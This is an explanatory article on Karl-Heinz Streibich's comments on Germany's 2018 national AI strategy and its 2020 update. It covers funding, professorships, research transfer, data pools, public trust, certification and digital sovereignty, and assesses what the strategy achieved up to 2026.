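# Karl-Heinz Streibich on Germany's national AI strategy and its 2020 update

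## Who is Karl-Heinz Streibich, and what did the AI strategy promise in 2018 and 2020?

Karl-Heinz Streibich, born in 1952, is a German manager who ran the business software maker Software AG from 2003 to 2018. He then moved into technology policy as co-president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, and as co-chair of Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), a government-backed network of AI experts. He held both posts when the German cabinet adopted its national AI strategy, the "Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz", in November 2018 and its update, the "Fortschreibung", in December 2020. He commented on the two documents as an adviser and a representative of business, not as a member of the government.

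### From Software AG to acatech

Streibich trained as a communications engineer and started in 1981 as a software developer at Dow Chemical. He rose through the computing businesses of ITT and Daimler-Benz, became deputy chief executive of the IT services company T-Systems, and took over as head of Software AG in 2003.

Streibich succeeded Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, at a ceremony in Berlin on 8 May 2018, joining the engineer Dieter Spath at the head of the academy acatech. According to acatech's *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues* (2018), he was to stay at Software AG until the end of July, so he held both jobs for almost three months. Chancellor Merkel raised the subject of AI in her speech at the ceremony. She said Germany had once been among the leaders in the field and was now discovering that it had fallen behind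 in putting the technology to widespread use.

That summer Streibich also succeeded Spath as co-chair of the platform, alongside the research minister, Anja Karliczek. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Change to joint leadership*, the notice of the handover, describes his role as "business expert" and lists his qualifications: he had set up an open platform at Software AG for Industrie 4.0 (the German term for networked manufacturing), had helped companies through digital transformation, and sat on the executive committee of Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association.

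He left the academy's presidency in March 2022. On 25 March, acatech (2022) announced that its executive board had elected Reinhard Ploss, the departing chief executive of the chipmaker Infineon, to replace him. There seems to be no notice of his exit from the platform, but the co-chair goes with an acatech presidency, which suggests that he gave up both at about the same time. He had left the platform by September 2022 at the latest, because fortiss, a software research institute in Munich, named Ploss as co-chair when it reported a change of working group heads there. MCML's *Platform Lernende Systeme* (2022), a notice of the same change from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, is dated 22 September.

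Streibich stayed on as a permanent guest of acatech's executive board, with the task of promoting digital sovereignty, the ability of Germany or Europe to run its digital infrastructure without depending on foreign suppliers. He also chaired the supervisory board of the Mobility Data Space, a venture in which public and private partners share transport data.

### acatech and the platform

acatech is a publicly funded academy with a mandate from the federal government and the Länder, the German states, to give independent advice on technology. It has been a national academy since 2008. Its members are scientists, mostly from engineering, the natural sciences and medicine, with some from the humanities and social sciences. Beside them stands a senate of leading figures from technology companies and the large research organisations. The double presidency follows from this arrangement. One president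 represents the scientific members and the other the senate, as acatech (2022) explained when Ploss resigned later that year. Streibich held the senate's side, so he was business's man in the academy as well as on the platform.

The platform is younger and has a narrower focus. The research ministry (BMBF) founded it in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech and a specialist group on autonomous systems within the High-Tech Forum, an advisory body on innovation policy. An office at acatech coordinates its work. About 200 experts from science, industry and civil society serve unpaid in seven working groups. Four of the groups deal with questions common to all uses of AI: the underlying technology, the future of work, security together with law and ethics, and business models. The other three each cover one field of application, namely transport, health care, and environments too dangerous for people.

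A steering committee above the working groups sets the platform's direction and chooses its subjects. The research minister and an acatech president have co-chaired it since the start, and the ministry appoints the members. acatech's *Lernende Systeme*, a description of the platform, names Karliczek and Streibich as chairs and lists ten other members. Seven came from companies, including Continental, Bosch and Infineon, and three from research, including Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

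Acatech and the platform are separate institutions, but they are easy to confuse because acatech proposed the platform, houses its office and supplies one of its chairs. Streibich's views are also easy to confuse with those of either institution. The platform's working groups produce its discussion papers, scenarios and recommendations, so a recommendation in one of them is not by itself evidence of what he thought.

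### The AI strategy of 2018

The ministries of research, economic affairs, and labour wrote the strategy together. The cabinet approved a paper of key points on 18 July 2018. The ministries then held expert forums and an online consultation, and the cabinet adopted the final strategy on 15 November.

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) set three equal aims. The government wanted to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, which would help keep the country competitive. It wanted AI to be developed and used responsibly and for the good of society. It also planned to fit AI into society "in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms" through public dialogue and active policy. The government wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a quality mark known around the world.

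The government limited itself to what it called "weak" AI, systems that solve specific problems, and left aside "strong" AI, systems that equal or exceed human intellect. It did not favor any one method, because it considered it impossible to predict reliably which techniques would succeed in which industries. It preferred to fund a broad research base that could respond to new developments.

The widely quoted funding figure for the strategy was three billion euros up to 2025. The 2019 federal budget contained 500 million euros, for 2019 and later years. To reach "around" three billion, the government added part of the growth in research spending that it had already planned in order to meet a separate target of spending 3.5 percent of national product on research and development. Most of the sum therefore depended on future budgets. The government also expected business, science and the Länder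 to contribute at least the same amount.

The federal government wanted to create "at least 100 additional professorships" in AI. It could not do this alone because Germany's states (Länder) are responsible for universities, so it committed only to exploring an "AI professorship programme" with them. The passage gives no date or budget for the posts. The government also promised to support junior researchers, make it easier for German AI experts abroad to return, and offer attractive conditions to foreign doctoral students and postdocs.

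**Research centres.** Germany already had several AI competence centres ("centres of excellence" in the strategy's English version). The government planned to expand these, found more, and join them into a national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs. It argued against a single national centre because the country's AI researchers, and the firms that might use their work, are spread over many regions. DFKI, which the government described as the world's largest research institute dedicated to AI, had a special role, having already produced more than 70 spin-off companies. Some centres would pursue new methods, while others would work on the problems of particular industries, with the core task of getting research results into products and processes that companies use.

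The transfer measures mainly targeted the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, many of them family-owned manufacturers. The government conceded that the large majority of firms had no experience with AI, even in industries where competitors were using it successfully. Its most concrete remedy was to put "AI trainers" in the existing Mittelstand 4.0 centres, which advise smaller firms on digital technology. At least 20 trainers were to start in 2019, and the centres were to reach at least 1,000 companies a year. The government also planned test beds with computing power and data where small firms could try out AI, a national map of working AI applications, and a doubled budget in 2019 for EXIST, its programme for university start-ups.

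The government also made commitments on data, trust and independence, with fewer figures. It would give companies better incentives to share data voluntarily, within data protection law, and build a trustworthy data infrastructure that included a cloud platform. It called explainable, accountable and transparent AI the key to public trust and promised to fund research on it. It also wanted critical hardware and software under German and European control, with "no dependency on third parties".

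The government meant to develop the platform that Streibich now co-chaired further, into a forum where people from politics, science and business would talk with civil society. The platform would also advise on cooperation in AI research and development, with practical recommendations on what business and society would prefer.

### The 2020 update

The government had planned to revise the strategy at the beginning of 2020, but the cabinet did not adopt the revision until 2 December, after seven expert forums and most of a year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The German Federal Government's *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2020) supplements the 2018 text. It regroups the original twelve fields of action under five headings: "Köpfe" (literally "heads", meaning skilled people), research, transfer and application, regulation, and society.

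| | AI strategy, November 2018 | 2020 update, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money up to 2025 | About €3 billion | €5 billion |
| Where it was to come from | €500 million in the 2019 budget, plus part of the planned growth in research spending | The original €3 billion, plus €2 billion from the stimulus package of June 2020 |
| Professorships | At least 100 additional posts | 100 new posts, with several routes to them |
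| Research network | At least twelve centres and hubs | Same target, with six centres in existence |
| Help for the Mittelstand | AI trainers to contact at least 1,000 companies a year | More trainers in more regions; courses for advisers in chambers and associations |
| Themes | Competitiveness, the public good, AI's place in society | Adds the pandemic, environment and climate, and European and international links |

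The governing coalition had agreed on the extra two billion euros six months before the revision, in its "Zukunftspaket" (future package), the part of the pandemic stimulus meant for new technology. The money was to go mainly into supercomputers and other computing infrastructure, access to previously closed data, lasting support for the competence centres, and hubs connecting those centres with regional companies. In December the government was still working out how to divide it. It also ruled out spending more than the five billion unless savings or revenue covered the excess immediately, completely and permanently.

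The new initiatives in the 2020 update focused on pandemics, sustainability and international cooperation. The government wanted to use AI against pandemics, for example to forecast outbreaks and develop vaccines. It also wanted to apply AI to environmental problems and reduce the energy that AI itself consumes. With the focus on cooperation abroad, the update mostly emphasised "AI Made in Europe" instead of the 2018 brand, "AI made in Germany".

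The 2018 strategy promised to create "at least 100" professorships, and the 2020 update promised to support the establishment of 100. The update added several ways to establish them. Some would be Alexander von Humboldt professorships for AI, a new award to bring internationally known researchers to Germany. Others would go to the competence centres, and joint programmes with the Länder would fund more. The universities of applied sciences, which work more closely with local firms, would also receive AI chairs, which the government justified expressly as a way of getting AI into the Mittelstand. The funding would run over several years so that later generations of researchers would also find openings. The government could promise only to lobby the Länder for better salaries.

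It justified the emphasis on people by citing a shortage of AI workers. In 2019, 30 percent of German companies that already used AI had AI vacancies, and 43 percent of those vacancies went unfilled.

The network of centres had six members: DFKI and five university centres, in Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig, Dortmund/St. Augustin, Munich and Tübingen. Application hubs, most of them not yet founded, were to bring the total to at least twelve. The federal government and the Länder offered the university centres permanent funding if they passed a scientific evaluation.

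The document's most candid passage was about transfer. A study for the economics ministry had found that only about six percent of the companies surveyed used AI. The government planned largely to expand what it had already begun. It would extend the trainer programme and take it to more places, and it would train staff at chambers of commerce and trade associations to advise companies. It also planned closer ties between firms and the research centres, an AI priority within EXIST and a yearly conference on transfer. It wanted to work with the platform on detailed examples of successful AI use that other companies could copy.

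Data infrastructure was a much larger subject in the 2020 update than in the 2018 strategy. The government now backed GAIA-X, a project for a secure European network of data services, and argued that Germany and Europe could build the world's largest pool of data from machines, industrial operations and transport. It also backed a "Datenraum Mobilität" (Mobility Data Space) for the transport data. Streibich later chaired the Mobility Data Space's supervisory board, and acatech credited him with bringing its founding partners together.

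## What did Streibich say about funding, professorships and transfer, and what came of them?

Streibich spoke most clearly about transfer from research to companies. He did so in December 2018 and May 2019, in the first months after the cabinet adopted the AI strategy.

### Transfer, and the case for starting from industry

The government presented the strategy at its Digital Summit in Nuremberg in December 2018, where Streibich appeared on behalf of the platform. According to acatech's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2018* (2019), he argued that a leading position in the AI race was possible. He thought it was even easier to develop digital platforms and AI out of industry than to start in the digital world and open up industry from there. His condition was that transfer between research and industry had to work well, and he said politicians could help by creating the right framework.

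The academy reported these points in indirect speech, so the wording may not be his. In the one sentence it quoted directly, which is milder, he said Germany had to use its "technological lead" in AI for successful applications that benefit people in daily life and at work. He presumably meant a lead in research, since Merkel had said seven months earlier, at the ceremony where he took office, that Germany had fallen behind in using AI widely.

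He seems not to have explained why industry should have the easier path, but other passages in the annual report suggest an answer. German manufacturers have decades of experience with their machines and customers, and they hold data from the use of those machines. An outside software company has neither and must get both from the manufacturers. The manufacturers lack AI methods, which research institutes can supply. On this reading, the whole argument depends on transfer, because without it the manufacturers have data and know-how but little AI.

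In the report's preface, signed in March 2019, Streibich and his co-president Dieter Spath wrote that Germany and Europe should move to the front in digitalisation and the application of AI instead of hurrying after pioneers from overseas. They believed that combining industrial strength with the advantages of the platform economy and AI "Made in Germany" could produce a new generation of global digital champions. Streibich had made a similar argument in Nuremberg.

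Streibich's practical contribution was an interactive map of German AI from Plattform Lernende Systeme. The platform had shown a version with more than 400 applications at the summit, and added research institutions in May 2019. Its press release, *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2019), gives the new totals as about 90 institutes and more than 500 applications. Users could filter the applications by industry, region and underlying technology. Streibich said German AI research had been in a good international position for many years, and the task now was to raise it to the top level and bring its results into business. The map showed who was researching what, he said, and "with that we create the basis for technology transfer", by which he meant successful networking between business and science.

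A map helps companies that don't use research because they don't know whom to ask, but it does much less for those that lack money, staff or usable data. The number of entries is also a weak measure of progress, because companies and institutes submitted their own entries through an online questionnaire and the platform accepted projects still under development. The rise from 400 to 500 entries in five months may reflect better publicity for the map as much as more AI in use.

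The government also built up institutions for transfer. In August 2024 the federal government (Bundesregierung) told parliament in a written answer, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung*, that it and the Länder had been giving the five university competence centres permanent funding since July 2022, as the 2020 update had offered. There were still six competence centres in total. The answer also describes four AI service centres, in development since 2022, which were to provide computing infrastructure and help move research into practice.

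### Was he right about industry?

Some evidence supports him. In *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, a paper for Bitkom, Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020) looked at AI research papers co-written by universities and companies between 2014 and 2018. Germany came fourth in absolute numbers, behind the United States, China and Britain, and they also considered it well placed relative to the size of its economy. So links between laboratories and firms existed when Streibich spoke. However, joint papers don't show that research led to products, and the period ends before any of the strategy's money could have had an effect.

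The federal government made a similar case in February 2024, in reply to the parliamentary group of the AfD, an opposition party. It said Germany was among the top five nations for AI publications and among the leaders in applying AI to robotics and medicine, but gave no figures for the applications.

The evidence on the other side has grown since 2018:

- German industry was slow to start. About three months after the cabinet adopted the strategy, Bitkom reported that only one company in nine used AI or was at least discussing it, although half of them thought it would matter greatly for German competitiveness.
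- Private capital went elsewhere. The AfD's question to the government cited Stanford University's AI Index for 2022, with private AI investment of $47.3 billion in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $2.3 billion in Germany.
- Companies were short of computing power. In the same answer the government considered public research well equipped to train large AI models but saw too little capacity for commercial users, especially the Mittelstand and start-ups.

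The largest problem for the argument is that the big advance after 2022 came in general-purpose models trained on text and images from the internet. Machine data gave German manufacturers no head start with these models, and the leading developers were digital companies, mostly American, with no factories of their own to learn from. Many German manufacturers now buy such models from outside, which Streibich had thought was the harder route.

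He saw one of the weaknesses himself. In *"Wir brauchen die Aufklärung 2.0"*, a pandemic-era interview in bdvb aktuell, the magazine of a German economists' association, he complained that European firms lacked a home market large enough for digital business. As head of Software AG, he had needed 24 different payroll systems for 26 European countries. He wanted a uniform economic area in which firms worth 40 to 80 billion could grow to 300 to 600 billion. In Nuremberg he had named transfer as the condition for success. A large enough home market is a second condition, which research policy cannot meet.

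The news report *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) described a government plan in August 2026 to catch up and become number three in AI, and concluded that the government had apparently given up on a real leading position. Before the Digital Summit of November 2026, Bergt's *Digitalgipfel* (2026) reported that experts were advising Germany against joining a race at all, and looked instead at areas of AI in which the country could do well.

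Streibich was comparing two routes, so his claim is hard to refute outright. It may still hold for software that runs machines, where access to the machine matters, but it has held up poorly as a forecast that Germany could lead in AI as a whole. His condition about transfer is still relevant, because that work remains unfinished eight years later. A government task force presented a new AI roadmap at the 2026 summit, and *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* (Menzel, 2026) describes the roadmap's main priority as getting the technology into wide use, ahead of more computing power and better models.

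### Funding

Streibich is not known to have commented publicly on the promised billions or the 100 professorships. He may have mentioned them in Buxmann's *Interview with Karl-Heinz Streibich on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021), a two-page piece in an information systems research journal.

Two of Streibich's remarks in the bdvb aktuell interview could be mistaken for comments on AI funding if quoted out of context. When discussing corporate responsibility and working conditions in supply chains, he said that performance measures are often too "input-oriented", with people pointing to what they have done or paid, when the effect achieved is "the measure of all things". He also said, about payments to the EU for a common economic area, that Germany should do whatever was necessary, even if it meant paying another hundred billion a year.

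Bitkom did comment on the money, through its president Achim Berg. Streibich sat on the association's executive committee in 2018, but Berg's statements should not be attributed to him. The day before the cabinet adopted the strategy, Bitkom (2018) calculated that three billion euros up to 2025 came to 500 million a year, and called this far too little for a technology the government itself considered so important. (Spread over the seven budgets from 2019 to 2025, the sum is closer to 430 million a year.) Berg also warned against spending billions on basic research and then banning the use of the results.

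After the 2020 update added two billion euros, Bitkom (2020) shifted its criticism from the amount of funding to the plan. It said the update lacked clear priorities and set no targets for its many projects, so nobody could later measure success or correct course. That complaint mattered, because it is now difficult to say what the money achieved, or even how much of it the government spent.

Early reports on the results were unfavourable. The KI Bundesverband (2023), the association of German AI companies, put actual spending at 1.28 billion euros by May 2023. In its view, Germany had good strategy papers but too few people putting them into practice.

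The most informative account dates from March 2024, when the Bundesregierung (2024) answered questions from the conservative CDU/CSU group. It had made 3.5 billion euros of additional money available: 500 million in each of the budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021, plus the two billion from the pandemic stimulus. It had paid out about 1.97 billion of this and committed another 1.04 billion in contracts and grants. Because the yearly tranches stopped after 2021, only half of the original three billion was made available. With five of the seven budget years over, the government had paid out about 39 percent of the promised five billion. Average spending since the start of 2019 was below 400 million a year, less than the rate Bitkom had called far too low.

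In its February 2024 answer to the AfD, the federal government put all federal investment in AI at 1.54 billion euros for 2022 and 2023, or about 770 million a year. This total covers AI spending in general, not only the strategy's extra funds, so it can't be added to the 1.97 billion or compared with it directly. The answer also gives a rare look at where the money went.

| Federal AI spending, € million | 2022 and 2023 | 2024, committed by February |
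|---|---|---|
| Research funding | 730 | 336 |
| Start-ups and small and medium-sized firms | 209 | 53 |
| Infrastructure | 182 | 61 |
| Professorships | 28 | 26 |
| Not clearly in one category | 391 | 360 |
| Total | 1,540 | 836 |

The last category is the government's total minus the four figures it gave. Of the 2022–23 total, the government could trace about 14 percent to start-ups and smaller firms and 47 percent to research. Some research grants also go to projects with companies, so the true share for transfer is probably higher. Even so, one would expect a different split if getting AI into the Mittelstand had been the first priority.

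Holders of the Humboldt professorships, whom the government had recruited, also called for more investment in AI when they met in Aachen in September 2023. One of them told a newspaper that investment had to rise tenfold. The government replied that it had studied their declaration and saw a large overlap with what it was already doing.

The strategy's funding period ended in 2025, and there seems to be no final account. Menhard (2026), in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, found in November 2026 that federal spending on AI and the financing of the new roadmap were still obscure. This is partly because the federal budget has no uniform classification for digital items, so outsiders have to identify them one by one (Bertschek, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2026, *Der Digitalhaushalt 2026*).

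The new roadmap partly addresses Bitkom's 2020 complaint. The ministries have agreed on goals, indicators and measures, according to *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) by the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, but the group considers the result more a report than a real strategy.

### Professorships

Bitkom liked the professorships from the start. Berg called the 100 posts a strong signal in 2018, but added that Germany also had to keep its experts in the country. A few months later he asked the government to fill at least 20 of them during 2019. By January 2020 the newspaper Tagesspiegel had counted only two, and one of those was doubtful. Huber and colleagues explained that a Max Planck institute in Tübingen had secured the researcher through the ordinary Humboldt programme before the strategy came out, and that the foundation then relabelled the post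 as an AI professorship, so it brought in no additional researcher.

They expected the other posts to be slow to fill as well. The Länder had to agree on money and equipment for each one, and a university then needs at least a year to make an appointment, even if all goes smoothly. Candidates were also scarce. Some 15 existing AI chairs were vacant at the end of 2018, and American companies were offering starting salaries of $300,000 to $500,000. They also objected that established professors would apply for the new chairs and, with their reputations, often win them. Each move would leave a vacancy at another university, so the new post would not increase the number of professors in the country.

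The government nevertheless reached its target of 100 AI professorships early. The CDU/CSU group dated the hundredth to May 2022, two months after Streibich left acatech's presidency. By August 2024 the government counted 150 "new additional" posts. For comparison, Huber and colleagues found about 200 AI professors at German universities in 2020, excluding universities of applied sciences.

The strategy's contribution to this is less certain. The 150 include the Humboldt posts and those at the competence centres, but also posts from the general tenure-track programme, German Research Foundation programmes, and joint appointments between universities and research institutes. Some of these would probably exist without an AI strategy. The Humboldt AI professorships, designed to bring in people from abroad, fell short of the 30 planned by 2024. The Bundesregierung (2025) reported 20 for 2020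 to 2024. They cost about 45 million euros up to 2025, and the programme runs until 2031.

The count also does not settle the objection about vacancies, because it covers posts and not people. Only a yearly census of AI professors would settle it. The government told parliament in December 2025 that it had no data on AI specialists leaving the country, so nobody can check whether Germany kept its experts, as Berg had demanded. Its figures for arrivals are small. A programme to interest young researchers abroad in German institutions had supported 537 people since 2020, and at least 23 of them had gone on to a longer-term job in Germany.

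### AI use in companies

The figures look best for companies' use of AI. A representative survey of 604 German companies with at least 20 employees, published in September 2025, found that 36 percent used AI, up from 20 percent a year earlier (Bitkom 2025). Another 47 percent were planning or discussing it, and the share for whom AI was "not an issue" had dropped from 41 to 17 percent. The margin of error for a sample of that size is roughly four points either way, so chance doesn't explain the 16-point rise in use.

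The longer trend is also upwards, from six percent in the study the government cited in 2020, but the increase is only approximate because that study and Bitkom's covered different companies and perhaps used different questions. Bitkom's survey also leaves out firms with fewer than 20 staff. The Mittelstand includes many such firms, and they are the least likely to have an AI specialist. A single figure for all larger firms can therefore hide a wide gap between a carmaker and a small workshop.

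Bitkom's survey was not designed to test whether the strategy caused any of this. The sharpest rise that Bitkom measured came in 2024 and 2025, six years after the first measures, when cheap, capable AI tools were reaching companies everywhere. A fair test would compare similar firms that did and did not get help from an AI trainer or a competence centre, or compare Germany with countries that had no such programme.

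It also doesn't measure the transfer Streibich was asking for. A machine builder whose office staff write letters with an American chatbot counts as a company that uses AI, even though this involves no transfer of German research. Measures of the transfer he wanted would include the number of products that came out of the competence centres, licences that firms bought from them, or spin-offs that survived.

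## What did he say about data, public trust and Europe's independence?

On 15 November 2018, the day the cabinet adopted the AI strategy, Streibich said the government was right to ask for data pools. But he added that patients would share their data only if they were certain that it was secure and that medical AI would benefit their health. His comments appeared in Plattform Lernende Systeme's press release that day, *The German federal government's AI strategy*.

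### Data pools

A data pool is data that several owners contribute and share. Pooling can help because a single hospital may see too few cases of a rare disease to train a reliable AI model, while ten hospitals together may have enough. The government wanted competition law to allow companies to form data partnerships and wanted public authorities to open their data to researchers and developers. It also planned to promote anonymisation, above all in health care.

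Streibich didn't explain why data pools depend on trust, but the reason is fairly clear in medicine. Companies can agree by contract to share readings from their machines, whereas health data come from people who may refuse. If many refuse, the pool stays small, and it may also be skewed because those who refuse can differ in age or illness from those who agree. Anonymisation helps meet his condition about security, but it gives patients no reason to expect a benefit.

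He proposed an open dialogue with all groups in society about the potential and risks of AI, which the platform offered to organise, and said this was the only way people would gain confidence in the technology. Experts from his own platform later took a different view in a white paper on AI in transport (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2024). They wrote that trust rests mainly on personal experience and emotion, and that winning it takes more than safety, transparency, data protection and regulation. If that also holds for medicine, patients will learn to trust a diagnostic system mostly by being treated with its help, and discussion beforehand can build only some of that trust.

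In *Digital Sovereignty*, an April 2021 paper for acatech, Kagermann, Streibich and Suder blamed insufficient standards, legal uncertainty and an unwillingness to share for holding back the exchange of industrial data. Public trust is not the main obstacle there. Years of efforts to get transport companies to commit their data had not produced the desired results. The three also warned that, without suitable rules, a shared data space might help the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, extend their dominance faster.

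The Mobility Data Space, which Streibich later helped to oversee, was an attempt to get around this reluctance. Software "connectors" link the participants' separate collections without gathering the data in one place, and each provider can attach conditions of use to what it supplies. This leaves companies in control of their data but gives them no motive to share it, and participation was voluntary.

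### Public judgment and certified AI

Streibich returned to the subject of trust on 16 November 2020, about two weeks before the cabinet adopted the 2020 update. The steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme had written a position paper, *Zukunftsfähigkeit mit KI sichern*, and he contributed a signed statement. The title of acatech's English press release, *Sustainable with AI* (2020), is misleading. "Zukunftsfähig" means fit for the future, and the paper is about coping with crises and depending less on foreign suppliers, not about the environment.

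In his statement, Streibich said new technologies become relevant only when people can assess their opportunities and risks. People can then accept a technology and help shape it, or make an informed decision to reject it. He wanted society to take part while new fields of technology were still taking shape. In 2018 he had presented dialogue as a way to win confidence, but he now also accepted that a well-informed public might reject a technology.

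However, he ended by calling public understanding the precondition for trust and acceptance, which suggests that he expected most people who understood AI to accept it. Survey evidence makes this doubtful. acatech's *TechnikRadar 2025* (2025), a survey of German attitudes to technology, found that people judge each application separately. For example, they saw a high benefit in monitoring data for internal security but remained ambivalent about the risks, so better explanations would not necessarily change their minds.

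In the interview with bdvb aktuell, Streibich described a large acatech project on why people support innovations in general but reject them close to home. As an example, he said that everyone wants better mobile coverage but nobody wants an antenna nearby.

Regina Ammicht Quinn of the University of Tübingen raised a more basic difficulty in the committee's own paper. She wrote that trustworthiness differs from users' trust in a technology. Developers have to create trustworthiness by making systems secure, transparent and ethically sound, and users must know the systems' limits, after which trust may follow. Streibich's statement dealt almost entirely with the public's part in this.

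On the developers' side, the committee proposed certification. It wanted AI systems to be lawful, ethical and robust against faults and manipulation, with the strictness of the rules depending on their "criticality". Criticality combines how much harm a system could do to people and their rights with how free they are to choose or avoid it. The options ranged from no regulation, through voluntary commitments and quality seals, to certification, official approval and bans. A film recommender would presumably fall near the lower end of this range and a system that steers cars near the upper end.

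The committee also saw certified AI as a commercial opportunity. acatech's *Strengthening the resilience of our economy and society* (2020) reports that at a meeting Streibich and Karliczek chaired in May 2020, the members concluded that it could become an important competitive factor against American and Chinese providers. There seems to be no statement on certification by Streibich himself, only his role as co-chair and his name on a paper with the same message. The European Commission (2019) had already hoped that an ethical approach, building on Europe's reputation for safe and high-quality products, would give its AI companies an advantage.

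This hope depends on customers preferring certified products enough to cover the cost of certification. If the law requires a certificate from everyone who sells in Europe, American and Chinese companies can get one too and spread the expense over more customers. The committee saw part of the danger and warned against overregulation.

Later assessments were less hopeful about rules as a source of strength. *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the conservative CDU, criticises EU lawmakers for paying little attention to whether their digital rules were easier to apply and more effective than rules elsewhere. SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, concluded in 2026 that regulation alone is not enough and that European technology companies also need industrial and competition policy that helps them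 grow.

### A second Enlightenment

Streibich's most sweeping remarks on technology come from the interview in issue 150 of bdvb aktuell, dated October to December 2020 in its imprint. The interview probably took place before that November's lockdown, because he was still asking how Germany could avoid a second shutdown.

He said technology had reached a level at which people needed "something like an Enlightenment 2.0". In his account, the first Enlightenment, in the age of Immanuel Kant, came as feudal rule gave way to more independence and division of labour. People had to cooperate in networks and govern themselves, so they had to rethink their relations with one another. Now, he said, they had to rethink their relation to technology, which was changing from a helper into an integral part of life.

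Streibich said that the more technology relieves people, the more they are in danger of degenerating, and that specialisation had already narrowed their cognitive range. He expected that technology would soon grasp and decide considerably more than humans do, which was why he considered the ethical debate about AI so important. But he also warned that Europeans must not make the mistake of only talking about it while others developed the technology further.

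Kant asked people to use their own understanding, and Streibich, in his statement for the steering committee, asked them to judge technologies for themselves. It is hard to see how they can do so once the technology understands more than they do. Streibich gave no answer in the interview. The committee's paper gives a partial answer by calling for human oversight and basing the requirements for explanation on how large a part AI plays in a decision. People can also judge whether a system does harm without understanding how it works, as they do with medicines.

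The German public seems to want firmer limits on technology than Streibich expected it to have. The polling institute forsa questioned 2,009 people for acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026). According to acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), the German report on the survey, Germans accept AI as a tool but not as an authority that makes decisions. Streibich's forecast was about what technology would be able to do, so the survey doesn't refute it, but it suggests that people would resist giving AI that role.

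The other conflict is between debating and building. The word "only" matters here because he wanted Europeans to do both at once. He did not say what should happen if the debate ended in rejection while competitors went ahead. The most natural reading that reconciles his statements is that society may reject particular uses of AI but should not stop developing it. He said something close to this when Plattform Lernende Systeme presented its progress report for 2020. He said society must keep discussing how to use AI and which changes it is willing to accept in return, but he did not list whether to use AI at all as a question.

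The Commission's argument is the best reply to his warning. If careful ethics makes European products more attractive, debating ethics is part of building them, not a distraction. The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, has nevertheless expressed a similar impatience. In her foreword to the final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission on competition and AI, she wrote that the commission's task had been to give practical recommendations, not to hold academic debates about principles.

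### Independence from American suppliers

Tanja Rückert, a Bosch executive, linked trust to independence in the steering committee's paper. She argued that only an independent digital infrastructure makes transparent and neutral AI possible, and that people and companies will then be more willing to share data. Streibich argued for digital sovereignty more in terms of power.

He told bdvb aktuell that Germans had long been proud of their roads and bridges, but that the infrastructure of the digital world consists of networks, clouds, applications and data spaces. He said Germany was at least as far behind in these as China had been in industrialisation ten years earlier. His interviewer, Willi Rugen, pointed out that the United States was preventing the Dutch company ASML from delivering chipmaking machines to China. Streibich took this as support for his argument. He said Europe had no counterweight,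 and asked who could guarantee that the United States would not one day threaten to switch off Microsoft or Google unless Germany gave up Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia.

Streibich took a calmer tone in the 2021 paper, which he wrote with Henning Kagermann, his predecessor at acatech, and Katrin Suder, a former state secretary in the defence ministry. After gathering views from more than 30 people, mostly in industry, the three defined digital sovereignty as the ability to choose freely how to carry out the digital transformation. This requires access to technology and data even in a crisis, people with the skills to assess and use them, and a single market in which companies can grow. They divided the technology into eight levels, from raw materials up to laws and values, and looked for the worst dependencies at each level.

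| Level | Main dependence in 2021 | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Microchips | Only TSMC and Samsung could make the most advanced chips | Concentrate on specialised and novel chips |
| Mobile networks | Three suppliers held over 75 percent of the market for radio access equipment | Open interfaces, so that operators can mix suppliers |
| Cloud infrastructure | Europe could not quickly replace the hyperscalers | Software that runs on any cloud, and cooperation under European law |
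| Operating systems and office software | Windows, iOS, Android and Microsoft Office | Open-source software in selected areas, with help from public purchasing |

They explained that customers become dependent on cloud providers because the providers tie ordinary computing and storage to their own application platforms. A customer who builds on such a platform cannot easily leave. "Containers", which package a program so that it runs on different clouds, reduce this dependence.

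The three authors rejected protectionism and did not want to exclude American or Chinese companies that meet European standards. They also identified some of the European leverage that Streibich had found lacking a few months earlier. The makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. In an extreme case, Europe could answer a threat to its access to Windows and Office by restricting access to European business management software, where SAP is the world market leader. It is impossible to tell whether Streibich had changed his mind or his co-authors had moderated his position.

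Critics had questioned the whole project before he gave the interview. In *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty* (2020), a study from the trade policy think tank ECIPE, Matthias Bauer and Fredrik Erixon argued that Europe and the United States would both gain much more by setting technical standards together. In the German version, *Europas Streben nach Technologiesouveränität*, they added that many sovereignty plans conflicted with the EU's own aims for its single market, trade and investment. An association of computer and communications companies supported the study, which is a reason for some caution but doesn't refute its arguments. In January 2020, Bitkom likewise insisted that digital sovereignty is possible only with strong and reliable partners, including some outside the EU.

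The 2021 paper answers much of this criticism by defining sovereignty as choice among suppliers, but it does not settle what to do if a trusted partner becomes unreliable, which was the case Streibich had in mind. Many companies now share his worry. In a survey of companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland by the market researchers Lünendonk, reported in E3 Magazine (2026), 83 percent thought it realistic that a cloud provider could restrict or cut off critical services on its own initiative, but only 57 percent had a strategy for switching providers. The survey measures how companies see the risk, not how likely a shutdown is. Their dependence is better established. According to *EU Digital Policy*, from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, more than 80 percent of German companies report relying on non-European digital providers.

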